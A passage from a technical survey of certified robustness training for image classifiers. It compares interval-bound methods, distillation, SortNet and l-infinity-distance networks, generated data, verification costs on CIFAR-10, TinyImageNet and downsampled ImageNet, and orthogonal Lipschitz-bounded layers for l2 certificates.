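| IBP | 48.51%, 35.28% | 52.59%, 35.09% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25%, 32.59% | 55.11%, 33.77% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 49.96%, 35.25% | not tested | not tested |
| SABR | 52.71%, 35.34% | 56.06%, 34.26% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28%, 35.41% | 55.29%, 34.49% | 54.18%, 35.27% |

Plain IBP reaches 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, both higher than its 2021 scores, without any attack in its loss. SABR has the highest clean accuracy of any ReLU network in the two tables, at 56.06%, but its certified accuracy is lower than IBP's was in 2021.

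### Why attacks and teachers help less at this radius

Mixing an attack with a bound in the training loss worked at 2/255 because the bound needed very little weight. At 8/255 it needs much more. In De Palma's experiments, the weight α of the bound in CC-IBP is 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's box grows from 1% of the radius to 70%. At 8/255, both losses are therefore much closer to plain interval training, so they can improve on it less.

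The input intervals are four times as wide at 8/255 as at 2/255, so more ReLUs are uncertain and branch-and-bound has more cases to split. IBP-R, which controls the intervals only through its penalty on uncertain ReLUs, came close to the leading methods at 2/255. At 8/255 its clean accuracy is still competitive, but its certified accuracy is more than seven points lower than IBP's.

Branch-and-bound also adds less certified accuracy at 8/255 than at 2/255. For the original MTL-IBP settings, Kaulen and colleagues list an increase from 51.35% with faster bounds alone to 63.24% with the full search at 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255. Training for the larger radius has to make the network easy to certify with simple bounds, which restricts the features it can use on clean images.

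The distillation experiments of Melis and colleagues give a rough measure of the bound term's effect on clean accuracy. A student trained without this term to imitate the probabilities of an adversarially trained CNN-7 had 77.08% clean accuracy and 41.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AD-CERT student, trained with the term, had 53.69% and 36.69%. The bound term lowered clean accuracy by about 23 points, compared with 9.4 at 2/255, although the two students at 8/255 had different teachers.

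A robust teacher recovers little of this loss. The table shows De Palma's averages, with 95% confidence intervals, for three methods with and without a teacher.

| Method | Clean without teacher | Clean with teacher | Certified without teacher | Certified with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 54.13% ± 0.32 | 55.18% ± 0.25 | 34.89% ± 0.39 | 35.05% ± 0.50 |
| SABR | 52.34% ± 0.18 | 53.14% ± 0.69 | 35.16% ± 0.29 | 35.11% ± 0.54 |
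| MTL-IBP | 54.22% ± 0.55 | 54.86% ± 0.48 | 35.06% ± 0.47 | 34.95% ± 0.70 |

Only CC-IBP's one-point gain in clean accuracy is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Certified accuracy did not change measurably for any method. De Palma attributes the weaker effect to the greater difference between teacher and student. A teacher with 78% clean accuracy relies on features that a student with 55% evidently cannot keep while remaining certifiable.

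The two distillation methods are also nearly tied. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same code and teacher, AD-CERT had 53.49% clean and 35.60% certified accuracy, and CC-Dist had 54.32% and 34.55%. In the same comparison at 2/255, the two methods' certified accuracy differed by more than five points.

### Neurons that compute a distance

The networks with the highest certified accuracy at this radius are not ReLU networks. They come from a research group at Peking University, unconnected with CROWN-IBP despite the shared surname Zhang. In Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, the group replaced the usual weighted sum and ReLU with a distance. Each neuron stores a vector w and an offset b, and computes

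u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b, over all inputs i.

The neuron outputs the largest difference between any input and its stored value, plus an offset. If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.9 and the stored values are 0.5 and 0.4, the differences are 0.3 and 0.5, so the output is 0.5 plus the offset.

If no input to a layer changes by more than ε, each difference changes by at most ε, and so does the largest of them. Every output of the layer therefore changes by at most ε, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The whole network is thus 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, meaning that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. Unlike the intervals in a ReLU network, this bound does not widen from layer to layer.

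The certificate follows from the scores on the unmodified image. A perturbation of size ε can lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε, so the prediction is safe if

margin / 2 > ε.

To certify a prediction at radius 8/255, the margin between the two highest scores must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. If those scores are −0.40 and −0.50, the margin is 0.10 and the prediction is certified for every radius below 0.05, or about 12.7/255. This check requires only one ordinary pass through the network, with no verifier or time limit.

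### Why an ordinary network cannot simply be made 1-Lipschitz

A linear layer is also 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. Networks built this way performed badly even on MNIST. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* by studying simple logical functions.

Suppose a classifier should output "yes" if at least one of 100 inputs is 1 and "no" if all are 0. A unit that weights the inputs equally can give each at most 1/100, so switching one input from 0 to 1 raises the unit's output by only 0.01. The best threshold is halfway, at 0.005. Adding 0.005 to every input reaches this threshold, so the classifier is robust only below a radius of 0.005. A unit that takes the maximum of the inputs outputs 0 or 1 instead, which allows a radius of 0.5.

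Zhang and colleagues prove that adding layers does not remove the problem. For any non-constant function of this type that depends only on how many of its d inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which no network of bounded linear layers and unit-by-unit activations can certify a radius above 1/(2d). Yet a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a radius of 1/2 exists for the same dataset. These networks lack an order statistic, such as the largest or the k-th largest input. An ℓ∞-distance neuron can compute the largest input directly, and two layers of such neurons can represent any logical function of binary inputs.

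Randomized smoothing, which works well for ℓ2 perturbations, is little help here either. According to the same paper, it cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates for radii much larger than the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this limit is about 4.6/255, up to a constant factor.

### Training distance networks

The first ℓ∞-distance network for CIFAR-10 had 33.30% certified accuracy, about the same as CROWN-IBP. Adding a small conventional network on top raised this to 35.42%, but the combination needed a more complicated certificate. The main difficulty was training. Only the input with the largest difference from its weight affects a neuron's output, so gradient descent gets information about only one of thousands of weights at a time.

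The group's remedy was to begin with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm,

(Σ |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

to which every input contributes, and to raise p from 8 to 1,000 during training. As p grows, this approaches the largest difference. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, the group found that the remedy had a harmful side effect. A layer with d inputs can now magnify a perturbation by a factor of d^(1/p). Over the six layers of their CIFAR-10 network, with p = 8, the factor is about 568, so a margin early in training says almost nothing about robustness.

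The original loss asked for a fixed margin on every image, and only 1.62% of the training images had reached it when training ended. Much longer training, of 4,000 passes through the data, left the share below 2.5%. Zhang and colleagues replaced this loss with

L = λ × cross-entropy(s × scores) + min(1, max(0, 1 − margin/θ)),

where s is a learned scale, θ is the target margin and λ falls towards zero as p rises. Cross-entropy dominates at first and enlarges margins without a fixed target. The second term takes over once the network is nearly 1-Lipschitz and margins have become meaningful. It is constant for misclassified images, so late training concentrates on images that the network already labels correctly.

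With the same architecture, a new loss alone raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 40.06% (the median of eight runs). This 6.8-point gain is almost eight times what ReLU networks gained from 2021 to 2026.

### SortNet

SortNet, from the 2022 paper, generalizes the distance neuron. It sorts the differences |xᵢ − wᵢ| from largest to smallest, giving a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and combines them with shrinking weights:

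u(x) = (1 − ρ) × (a₁ + ρa₂ + ρ²a₃ + …),

leaving out any offset. With ρ = 0 only the largest difference counts, which gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. With ρ = 0.85 the first three weights are 0.150, 0.128 and 0.108, so many inputs influence the result. The neuron is still 1-Lipschitz, because a perturbation of size ε moves each sorted value by at most ε and the weights add up to no more than 1.

Sorting thousands of values in every neuron would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the sum by random sampling. During training, they drop each difference with probability ρ and keep the largest one left. The result is the largest difference with probability 1 − ρ, and the second largest with probability ρ(1 − ρ), since the largest must be dropped and the second largest kept. Continuing down the list gives the weights in the formula, so the average result equals the sum. Training takes about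 as long as for an ordinary network because it needs neither attacks nor interval bounds.

SortNet reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. That is 1.2 points more clean accuracy and 4.6 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT, the ReLU network with the highest certified accuracy. CC-Dist has 0.3 points more clean accuracy than SortNet but 4.9 points less certified accuracy. SortNet therefore improved certified accuracy at this radius, but the loss of clean accuracy stayed at the level of the best ReLU networks, 36.4 points.

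The advantage disappears at 2/255, where SortNet trails CC-Dist by 13.8 points of clean accuracy and 7.7 points of certified accuracy. This is probably because SortNet's architecture imposes the same restriction at every radius. At a small radius, a ReLU network can keep more sensitive features and be verified with branch-and-bound, but SortNet's restriction can't be loosened in a comparable way.

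### Generated training data

Adversarial training benefits from extra images generated by a diffusion model. In 2024, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks do too (*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*). Their diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so it added no outside photographs. They generated pools of 50,000 to 10 million images. Each pass through the data still contained 50,000 images, 70% generated and 30% real, so a larger pool added variety without adding training steps.

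They trained SortNets and ℓ∞-distance networks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, all with six layers of up to 5,120 neurons. The table gives the run with the highest certified accuracy for each combination, plus SortNet's original score.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, original score | none | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0.85 | none | 53.38% | 39.72% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0.85 | 10 million | 53.29% | 41.32% |
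| SortNet, ρ = 0 | none | 56.09% | 37.44% |
| SortNet, ρ = 0 | 10 million | 54.75% | 41.78% |
| ℓ∞-distance network | none | 57.34% | 34.25% |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 1 million | 62.02% | 37.53% |

The best certified accuracy, 41.78%, is 1.39 points higher than SortNet's original score. The introduction to Altstidl and colleagues' paper gives the gain as 3.95 points, but that is the ℓ2 gain, and the abstract and results have both figures right. The team ran each configuration only once and warns that a different random seed or a small change in settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. In a 2026 comparison, De Palma still names SortNet as the leader at this radius and cites generated data as a way to improve it further.

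SortNet's certified accuracy rose, but its clean accuracy was 54.75%, compared with 54.84% for the original network. Altstidl and colleagues found that the extra data mostly enlarged the certified radii on test images.

With one million generated images, the ℓ∞-distance network reached 62.02% clean accuracy, 6.9 points above CC-Dist, and its certified accuracy of 37.53% also exceeds that of every ReLU network. It loses 29.3 points of clean accuracy relative to the undefended CNN-7, the smallest loss of any certified network discussed here for this radius. Part of its lead over SortNet in clean accuracy comes at the expense of certified accuracy, which is 4.3 points lower than SortNet's.

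Without generated images, Altstidl and colleagues got 34.25% certified accuracy from the ℓ∞-distance network, whereas the paper that introduced the improved loss reported 40.06%. Their rerun of SortNet, by contrast, came within 0.7 points of the original result. The distance network's 3.3-point gain from generated data is therefore measured from an unusually low starting point.

### Is there too little data?

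Extra data helped networks that had been overfitting heavily. Without generated data, changing ρ from 0.85 to 0 widened SortNet's gap between training and test accuracy from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy. With generated data, the same change slightly raised certified accuracy. The smaller weights on lower-ranked differences therefore seem to have helped mainly by reducing overfitting, which a larger dataset also does.

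Using more than one million generated images brought little or no further gain. For SortNet with ρ = 0 and the longest training schedule, certified accuracy was 41.76% with one million images, 41.52% with five million and 41.78% with ten million. For the distance network, it fell slightly, from 37.53% to 37.20% and then 37.03%. Earlier work on adversarial training had found gains of about 2.5 points from increasing the pool from one million to 100 million images. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that once there is enough data, certified training needs better algorithms or larger models.

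A lack of training data may limit accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, generated data raised SortNet's certified accuracy at the same radius from 9.20% to 17.28% and its clean accuracy from 24.93% to 27.58%.

The evidence suggests that a shortage of data is not what limits ReLU networks. In a first test, Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to the mixed-loss training of De Palma and colleagues, and performance became much worse. They did not pursue the method further, so better settings might change the result.

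### Are interval bounds or ReLU networks the limit?

Few robust images still lack a proof, so loose bounds at verification hold back certified accuracy only slightly. AD-CERT has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points, which would still leave the network below SortNet. Loose bounds matter more during training, when the network loses useful features as the intervals are made narrow.

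SortNet tests part of this explanation, because its bounds do not widen from layer to layer. Its certified accuracy is about five points higher than that of the best ReLU networks, but its clean accuracy is barely higher. So keeping the bounds from widening is not enough to restore clean accuracy, at least when every layer has to be 1-Lipschitz.

De Palma suggests that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime", and some theory supports this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Mirman and others that interval bounds cannot certify any conventional network perfectly on a certain dataset of three points. Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance network, by contrast, can be certified on every image of any dataset whose classes are far enough apart. Its first layer measures the distance to each training image, and its second picks the nearest image of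 each class. CIFAR-10 meets the condition, and this construction would work up to a radius of 0.106, or 27/255, well above 8/255.

These theorems explain less than they may seem to. The three-point result concerns the largest radius at which a perfect classifier could exist, and for CIFAR-10, 8/255 is less than a third of that radius. The result also applies to interval bounds, not to branch-and-bound. The construction with distance neurons memorizes training images, which does not ensure good accuracy on new ones.

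Adversarial training gives reason to doubt that ReLU networks themselves are the obstacle. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, a seven-layer ReLU network, withstands AutoAttack on 41.62% of test images. That is about the same share as the best SortNet can certify, and the teacher has 23 points more clean accuracy than that SortNet. If most of these images have no adversarial example within the radius, a seven-layer ReLU network can be both robust and fairly accurate. The difficulty would then be training one that a verifier can also certify.

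Altstidl and colleagues mention research suggesting that unavoidable error limits certified accuracy, because some images may be too ambiguous to classify robustly. Ambiguity could explain a ceiling near 42% only if attacks stronger than AutoAttack fooled the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench on nearly half of the images it still classifies correctly. That model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius.

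### Would larger networks or better training help?

Network size is the least tested explanation. Altstidl and colleagues enlarged their ℓ2 networks, with some benefit, but not their ℓ∞ networks, which consist mostly of fully connected layers. Doubling the width of such layers roughly quadruples the computation. Kaulen and colleagues compared several sizes of ReLU network, but only at 2/255. Larger networks help adversarial training at 8/255, but in interval training extra layers can also widen the bounds.

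The evidence that training methods matter is stronger. The new loss for distance networks raised certified accuracy by more than generated data did in any of the ℓ∞ experiments on CIFAR-10, without changing the architecture. De Palma proposes distilling robust teachers into 1-Lipschitz networks, which would combine the strongest architecture at this radius with a method that has so far helped mainly at smaller radii.

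Altstidl and colleagues found that many test images have certified radii well beyond 8/255, but the extra margin doesn't raise certified accuracy at 8/255. As another possible improvement, they suggest using smaller training targets for images that are already robust, which has worked in adversarial training. In a 1-Lipschitz network, this might free some capacity for the 45% of test images that SortNet misclassifies even without perturbation.

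## TinyImageNet and downsampled ImageNet at ℓ∞ radius 1/255

ReLU networks hardly improved on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 2021, but they improved greatly on the two larger datasets, where the radius is a single brightness step. On TinyImageNet, the best clean accuracy of a certified CNN-7 rose from about 26% in 2021 to 44% in 2026. An undefended CNN-7 reaches 47.96%, according to Mao and colleagues.

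### What more classes and larger images change

Undefended accuracy is about half of what the same architecture reaches on CIFAR-10, which keeps every certified score low. Adversarial training at this radius lowers clean accuracy by only about a point. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, explains that researchers test on the official validation images, 10,000 for TinyImageNet and 50,000 for downsampled ImageNet.

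To certify an image, a verifier must prove that 9 margins are positive on CIFAR-10, 199 on TinyImageNet and 999 on downsampled ImageNet. If it fails to prove any one of them, the image is not certified. TinyImageNet and downsampled ImageNet images also have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the verifier has more units to bound and more ReLUs to split.

Adding classes slows some training methods much more than others. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds all the margins in one pass, so Gowal and colleagues could train on downsampled ImageNet as early as 2018. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, and Mao and colleagues took about 78 hours to train with it on TinyImageNet, compared with 19 hours for IBP. The computation in CROWN-IBP's backward pass also grows with the number of classes, so 200 classes require about 20 times as much of it as ten.

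### Loss fusion

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this dependence on the number of classes with a technique called loss fusion. It starts from the cross-entropy loss, which can be written as

L = log S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ),

and mᵢ is the correct class's margin over wrong class i. CROWN-IBP bounds each margin separately and then puts the lower limits into this formula. Loss fusion treats S as the network's only output and bounds it directly.

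To do this, it first gets rough limits for each margin from interval propagation. Between these limits it replaces the curve exp(−mᵢ) with the straight line that joins the curve's end points, which never lies below the curve. The sum of these lines is a single linear function of the margins. One backward pass therefore traces it to the pixels, however many classes there are, and gives an upper limit on S. (The paper's text calls this a lower bound, but only an upper bound on S can bound the loss from above.)

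Fusion can also make the bound tighter. Suppose that there are two wrong classes, with margins 1 + t and 1 − t, and that a perturbation can move t anywhere between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives S ≤ 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a loss of 1.10. But the two margins can't both be 0, because they always add up to 2. On the range from 0 to 2, the straight line above exp(−m) is 1 − 0.432m. Adding the two lines cancels t and gives

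S ≤ 1 + 2 − 0.432 × 2 = 2.14,

or a loss of 0.76, which is the true worst case. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser if both calculations start from the same margin limits. In practice, CROWN-IBP's separate margin limits may be tighter than the interval limits used in fusion, so the proof doesn't settle which bound is better on a real network.

On CIFAR-10 with CNN-7, fusion cut the time for a pass through the training data from 4.7 times that of ordinary training to 2.8 times. On TinyImageNet, training without fusion ran out of memory on four graphics cards, while training with it took 2.9 times as long as ordinary training.

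Accuracy improved much less. Xu and colleagues' CNN-7 reached 21.58% clean and 12.69% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 21.46% and 12.04% for plain IBP. A larger network, WideResNet, did better, at 27.82% and 15.86%. With better tuning in Mao and colleagues' 2025 grid search, a CNN-7 trained using CROWN-IBP with loss fusion reached 28.44% and 22.14%, a higher certified accuracy than SABR reached in the same search. The methods that have led since then compute their bound term from intervals, so they don't need loss fusion.

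### Scores on TinyImageNet

The last column gives the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points, relative to the undefended CNN-7. Exp-IBP is a third mixed loss from the paper that introduced CC-IBP and MTL-IBP.

| Year | Method | Scores from | Clean | Certified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, WideResNet | Xu and colleagues | 27.82% | 15.86% | 20.1 |
| 2021 | IBP, short schedule | Mao and colleagues | 25.92% | 17.87% | 22.0 |
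| 2022 | SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 25.69% | 18.18% | 22.3 |
| 2023 | SABR | Mao and colleagues | 28.85% | 20.46% | 19.1 |
| 2023 | STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 28.98% | 22.16% | 19.0 |
| 2024 | SABR, evaluated later | De Palma | 38.68% | 25.85% | 9.3 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 37.56% | 26.09% | 10.4 |
| 2024 | Exp-IBP | De Palma | 38.71% | 26.18% | 9.3 |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, smaller α | De Palma | 41.28% | 26.53% | 6.7 |
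| 2026 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 43.78% | 27.88% | 4.2 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% | 7.9 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% | 8.2 |

CC-Dist has the smallest loss of clean accuracy, 4.2 points on TinyImageNet, compared with 9.7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The difference is partly because the undefended network is less accurate on TinyImageNet. Relative to the undefended network's accuracy, the loss is about 9% on TinyImageNet and about 11% on CIFAR-10. The TinyImageNet radius is also half as large.

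The retuned MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, 2.8 points above CC-Dist, but its clean accuracy is 4.0 points lower. Compared with AD-CERT, it has 2.5 points more certified accuracy and only 0.3 points less clean accuracy. An automated search over the settings of a 2024 method raised certified accuracy more here than either form of distillation did.

As on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues got a much lower certified accuracy than De Palma when they reran CC-Dist. They certified 23.57% of the images, 4.3 percentage points less than De Palma, although their network matched De Palma's in clean accuracy (43.79%) and did slightly better under AutoAttack (32.66%). The two networks resist attacks about equally well, so the disagreement is about how much of that robustness a verifier can prove. Melis and colleagues used a different teacher and different verification software, and they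 suggest that more tuning could narrow the gap.

### A smaller weight on the bound term

The largest jump in the table came between 2023 and 2024, when clean accuracy rose by almost ten points. SABR's clean accuracy rose by the same amount with no change to its loss, from 28.85% in its first evaluation to 38.68% in the later one. Much of the progress must therefore come from the settings.

The most important setting is how much the bounds influence training. Mao and colleagues' retuned SABR network, trained with a box of 40% of the full radius, reached 30.58% clean and 20.96% certified accuracy. De Palma's SABR networks, trained with a box of 0.4% of the full radius, averaged 41.13% clean and 26.46% certified. De Palma also used a stronger weight penalty and a different verifier, so the box size may not explain the whole difference. Still, both accuracies rose by at least five points without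 a teacher or a new method.

CC-IBP followed the same pattern. The original experiments had given the bound a weight α of 0.01 on TinyImageNet and 0.05 on downsampled ImageNet. Both were at least as large as the 0.01 used on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although the radius was half as large. De Palma lowered the weights to 0.003 and 0.005, stopping before certified accuracy began to fall.

On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist has 5.1 points more clean accuracy than Exp-IBP, the best of the 2024 mixed losses. CC-IBP with the smaller weight and no teacher achieves half of that gain. The teacher contributed about four fifths of the 1.7-point gain in certified accuracy. De Palma chose the weights by their results on the evaluation images, as is usual in this field, so all these scores may be slightly too high.

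Lowering the weight α can also raise clean accuracy while reducing certified accuracy. With α at 0.05, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network reached 35.97% clean and 27.73% certified accuracy. With α at 0.002, De Palma's averaged 41.20% and 26.37%, which is 5.2 points more clean accuracy but 1.4 points less certified accuracy.

Once De Palma tuned this weight for each method, the choice of loss made little difference. The table shows results with and without an adversarially trained teacher, averaged over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the other methods.

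| Method | Clean without teacher | Clean with teacher | Certified without teacher | Certified with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| SABR | 41.13% | 43.92% | 26.46% | 27.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 41.20% | 43.85% | 26.37% | 27.26% |
| IBP-R | 41.10% | 44.19% | 25.95% | 27.02% |

Without a teacher, the four methods are within a quarter of a point of each other in clean accuracy. Distillation raises them all by 2.5 to 3.1 points, more than it did on CIFAR-10 at either radius. The teacher and student are also closer in clean accuracy here than on CIFAR-10, which fits De Palma's explanation that distillation works best when the two networks are similar.

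### Scores on downsampled ImageNet

The loss of clean accuracy in this table is relative to De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7, which scores 40.30%, so it leaves out the accuracy already lost to adversarial training.

| Year | Method | Scores from | Clean | Certified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | De Palma | 15.96% | 6.13% | 24.3 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, WideResNet | Xu and colleagues | 16.23% | 8.73% | 24.1 |
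| 2022 | SortNet | De Palma | 14.79% | 9.54% | 25.5 |
| 2024 | SABR, evaluated later | De Palma | 20.33% | 12.39% | 20.0 |
| 2024 | Exp-IBP | De Palma | 22.73% | 13.30% | 17.6 |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, smaller α | De Palma | 25.94% | 13.69% | 14.4 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 28.17% | 13.96% | 12.1 |

Clean accuracy barely changed for the first four years and has nearly doubled since. Certified accuracy more than doubled between 2018 and 2024 but has risen by only 0.7 points since. Clean accuracy has risen by 5.4 points since Exp-IBP, with 3.2 points due to the smaller α and 2.2 to the teacher.

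At a certified accuracy of 14%, about six in seven test images lack a proof of robustness. Most of these are among the 72% of test images that the CC-Dist network mislabels even without perturbation. The network labels another 10% correctly, but AutoAttack finds perturbations that make it mislabel them. Only about 4% withstand the attacks but lack a proof, so even a perfect verifier could not raise this network's certified accuracy above 18%, and any larger gain would require a network that classifies better.

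### What verification costs

De Palma reports that verifying one network on downsampled ImageNet takes roughly 12 days on a single graphics card, about three times as long as training it. A separate estimate, extrapolated from the first 500 images, is 14 days for CC-Dist and 9 for CC-IBP. On TinyImageNet, the estimates are 77 hours for CC-Dist and 45 for CC-IBP.

The verifier seems to spend almost all of this time on images it never resolves. On TinyImageNet, about 440 images survive AutoAttack but have no certificate under CC-Dist. If each uses the full limit of 600 seconds, they take 73 hours, close to the whole estimate. Mao and colleagues' STAPS network has only 26 unresolved images, which would take about 7 hours at their limit of 1,000 seconds, roughly their measured total. A smaller weight on the bound therefore makes verification slower. A longer time limit would lengthen verification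 almost in proportion.

De Palma shortens verification by using a quick bound to rule out some incorrect classes, so the search considers only those that remain. Based on De Palma's estimates, verifying the six CC-Dist and six CC-IBP networks for downsampled ImageNet would still take about 138 days on one GPU.

These computing demands limit which experiments researchers run. De Palma tested the teacher with SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R on the smaller datasets but skipped downsampled ImageNet because of the computation required. Mao et al. and Melis et al. did not go beyond TinyImageNet. According to Kaulen et al., Mao et al.'s grid search needed up to 250 evaluations. At 12 days each, 250 full verifications on downsampled ImageNet would occupy one card for more than eight years. Kaulen et al. avoid this during their own search by ranking settings with bounds that need less computation.

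Few experiments have been run on downsampled ImageNet, which makes it harder to tell whether certified accuracy there has reached a limit. On TinyImageNet, thorough tuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 26.09% to 30.67%, well above what seemed possible from the published scores. Similar tuning might produce comparable gains on downsampled ImageNet.

### Images larger than 64 × 64

A full-size ImageNet image has about 12 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so a convolutional network with the same layers would have roughly 12 times as many units for a verifier to bound.

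Every ℓ2 certificate also guarantees robustness within a smaller ℓ∞ radius. On a full-size ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255, so guaranteeing the 1/255 used on the smaller images would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.52.

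## ℓ2 perturbations: networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Like SortNet, the certified networks for full-size ImageNet limit how fast their class scores can change, but in the ℓ2 norm instead of the ℓ∞ norm. SortNet improved certified accuracy but not clean accuracy, whereas both have risen for ℓ2-certified networks since 2021.

### The certificate

A function is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. Suppose that a network is 1-Lipschitz and that F(x) is its list of class scores for an image x. A perturbation δ then moves this list by at most the perturbation's own length:

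‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The prediction changes only if another class catches up with the top one. For a given movement of the scores, the margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls by some amount t and the runner-up's score rises by the same t. The margin then shrinks by 2t, while the list of scores moves a distance of √(t² + t²) = √2 × t. A perturbation of length ε limits t to ε/√2, so it can shrink the margin by at most √2 × ε. The prediction is therefore safe against every perturbation shorter than

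certified radius = (top score − runner-up's score) / √2.

If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3/1.414, or 0.21. This certifies the image at 36/255 (0.14) but not at 72/255 (0.28). The three standard radii require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60.

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the divisor becomes L × √2. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), shows why a large margin doesn't guarantee robustness when L is large or unknown. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

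### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

Nobody can efficiently compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so designers bound the constant of each layer instead. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so a network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix W can stretch an input, so dividing W by that factor makes the layer 1-Lipschitz.

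That simple fix often gives a loose bound. Suppose one layer leaves the first of two values unchanged and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and leaves the second unchanged. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants is 1, but together the layers halve both values, so the true constant is 0.5. The certified radius is then half as large as it could be.

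Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste. A matrix is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that changes nothing. It preserves the length of every input:

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖².

A chain of orthogonal layers also preserves length, so for the linear layers the product of the constants is exact.

Orthogonality also helps training. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, explain that the gradients of a 1-Lipschitz network vanish as they pass back through the layers unless every layer preserves their length. If each of 32 layers shrank the gradient by a tenth, only 3% of it would reach the first layer.

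ReLUs also shorten vectors, because they set negative values to zero. Many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which only reorders values. It takes them in pairs and puts the larger one first, so (0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.7, 0.2). Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, but Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that MaxMin performs better in practice.

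A layer that cannot increase the distance between two inputs also cannot amplify a small but useful difference between two classes. Lai and colleagues formalize this by proving that the smaller a network's Lipschitz constant, the less training can reduce a loss that requires a large margin on every image.

### Layer designs from Cayley to BRONet

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small table of weights, the kernel, across the image. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) points out that making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. The paper instead moves the calculation to the frequency domain, where a convolution with wrap-around edges becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. If each of these matrices is orthogonal, so is the whole convolution.

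In the table, V stands for weights that training can change freely, and A = V − Vᵀ.

| Design | Year | How it limits the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | Computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ for each frequency |
| SOC | 2021 | Computes I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, cut off after a few terms |
| AOL | 2022 | Rescales V by sums of the entries of VᵀV, ignoring their signs |
| SLL | 2023 | Subtracts a rescaled ReLU layer from its own input |
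| LiResNet | 2023 | Estimates each block's constant and penalizes their product |
| BRONet | 2025 | Computes I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ for each frequency |

Cayley, SOC and BRONet aim for exactly orthogonal layers. AOL and SLL guarantee only that a layer never increases the distance between two inputs, though Hu and colleagues report that training usually brings such layers close to orthogonality.

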